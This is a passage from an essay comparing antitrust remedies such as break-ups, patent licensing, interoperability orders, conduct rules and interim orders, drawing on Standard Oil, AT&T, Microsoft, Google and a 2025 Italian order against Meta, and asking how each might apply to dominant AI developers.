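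Some apparent monopolies disappeared before the law could do much. In February 2007 the *Guardian* asked in a headline whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly, and Facebook had more visitors worldwide by the following year. In 2001, when AOL dominated instant messaging, the FCC approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on condition that AOL let its users exchange messages with other companies' users before it offered advanced features such as video. The FCC dropped the condition in 2003 because AOL's lead had shrunk. These examples are a reason to wait before acting on a new company's market share. But they can make waiting look safer than it is, because people easily forget how long customers paid too much in markets where competition did not end the monopoly.

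### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Example | From lawsuit to remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Standard Oil | 1906 to 1911 | Limited competition among the new companies for about a decade |
| Break-up | AT&T | 1974 to 1984 | AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% to under half in 12 years |
| Patent licensing | AT&T | 1949 to 1956 | Citations of its patents rose 17%, but only outside telecommunications |
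| Interoperability and conduct rules | Microsoft | 1998 to 2002 | Windows kept most of its market; rivals grew in browsers and phones |
| Data sharing and conduct rules | Google | 2020 to 2026 | No data shared by May 2026; appeal pending |

The government took about four and a half years to break up Standard Oil and about as long to get a conduct decree against Microsoft, so break-ups were not always slower than other remedies. A break-up can still take much longer to affect competition, especially if the new companies keep the same owners or territories. The AT&T break-up worked better because the new local companies had no long-distance business to protect, so they had little reason to give AT&T's competitors poor connections.

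A court order to license patents can work quickly because the patented information is already public. It would probably have less effect on an AI developer, whose advantages lie mostly in unpublished methods, trained weights, computing power and staff. Making the developer release its weights would come closer to the 1956 decree, but the model might be out of date within months. Anyone could also remove the model's safeguards, so a government would have to weigh the added competition against the risk of misuse.

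Interoperability remedies let a competitor's product work with the dominant firm's. They suit markets where customers are stuck because they can't take their programs, contacts or records with them. But the dominant firm writes the technical documentation its competitors need, and it has little reason to write it well. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to work with Windows. Samba is a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows computers. Samba's developers got the documentation on workable terms only in late 2007, after Microsoft had lost a court challenge. An AI developer could similarly delay moving a customer's agents, permissions and stored history to a rival.

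Conduct rules are easier to adjust and less disruptive, but someone has to keep checking that the company obeys them. Their effects are also hard to see, because success often means the company did not do something. They may suit AI best when they address a specific practice, such as an exclusive deal to put one chatbot on a phone. A rule against such deals that applied to all developers would still be useful if a different one took the lead.

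Temporary orders are the fastest option. In December 2025, before reaching a final ruling on whether Meta had abused a dominant position, Italy's competition authority ordered the company to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The order came about five months after the authority began investigating Meta's use of AI in the app. The authority risked restraining a company that had done nothing wrong, but a temporary order is easier to undo than a break-up. Five months is still a long time in AI, but it is much closer to the pace at which developers overtake each other than the thirteen years the US government spent on its case against IBM.
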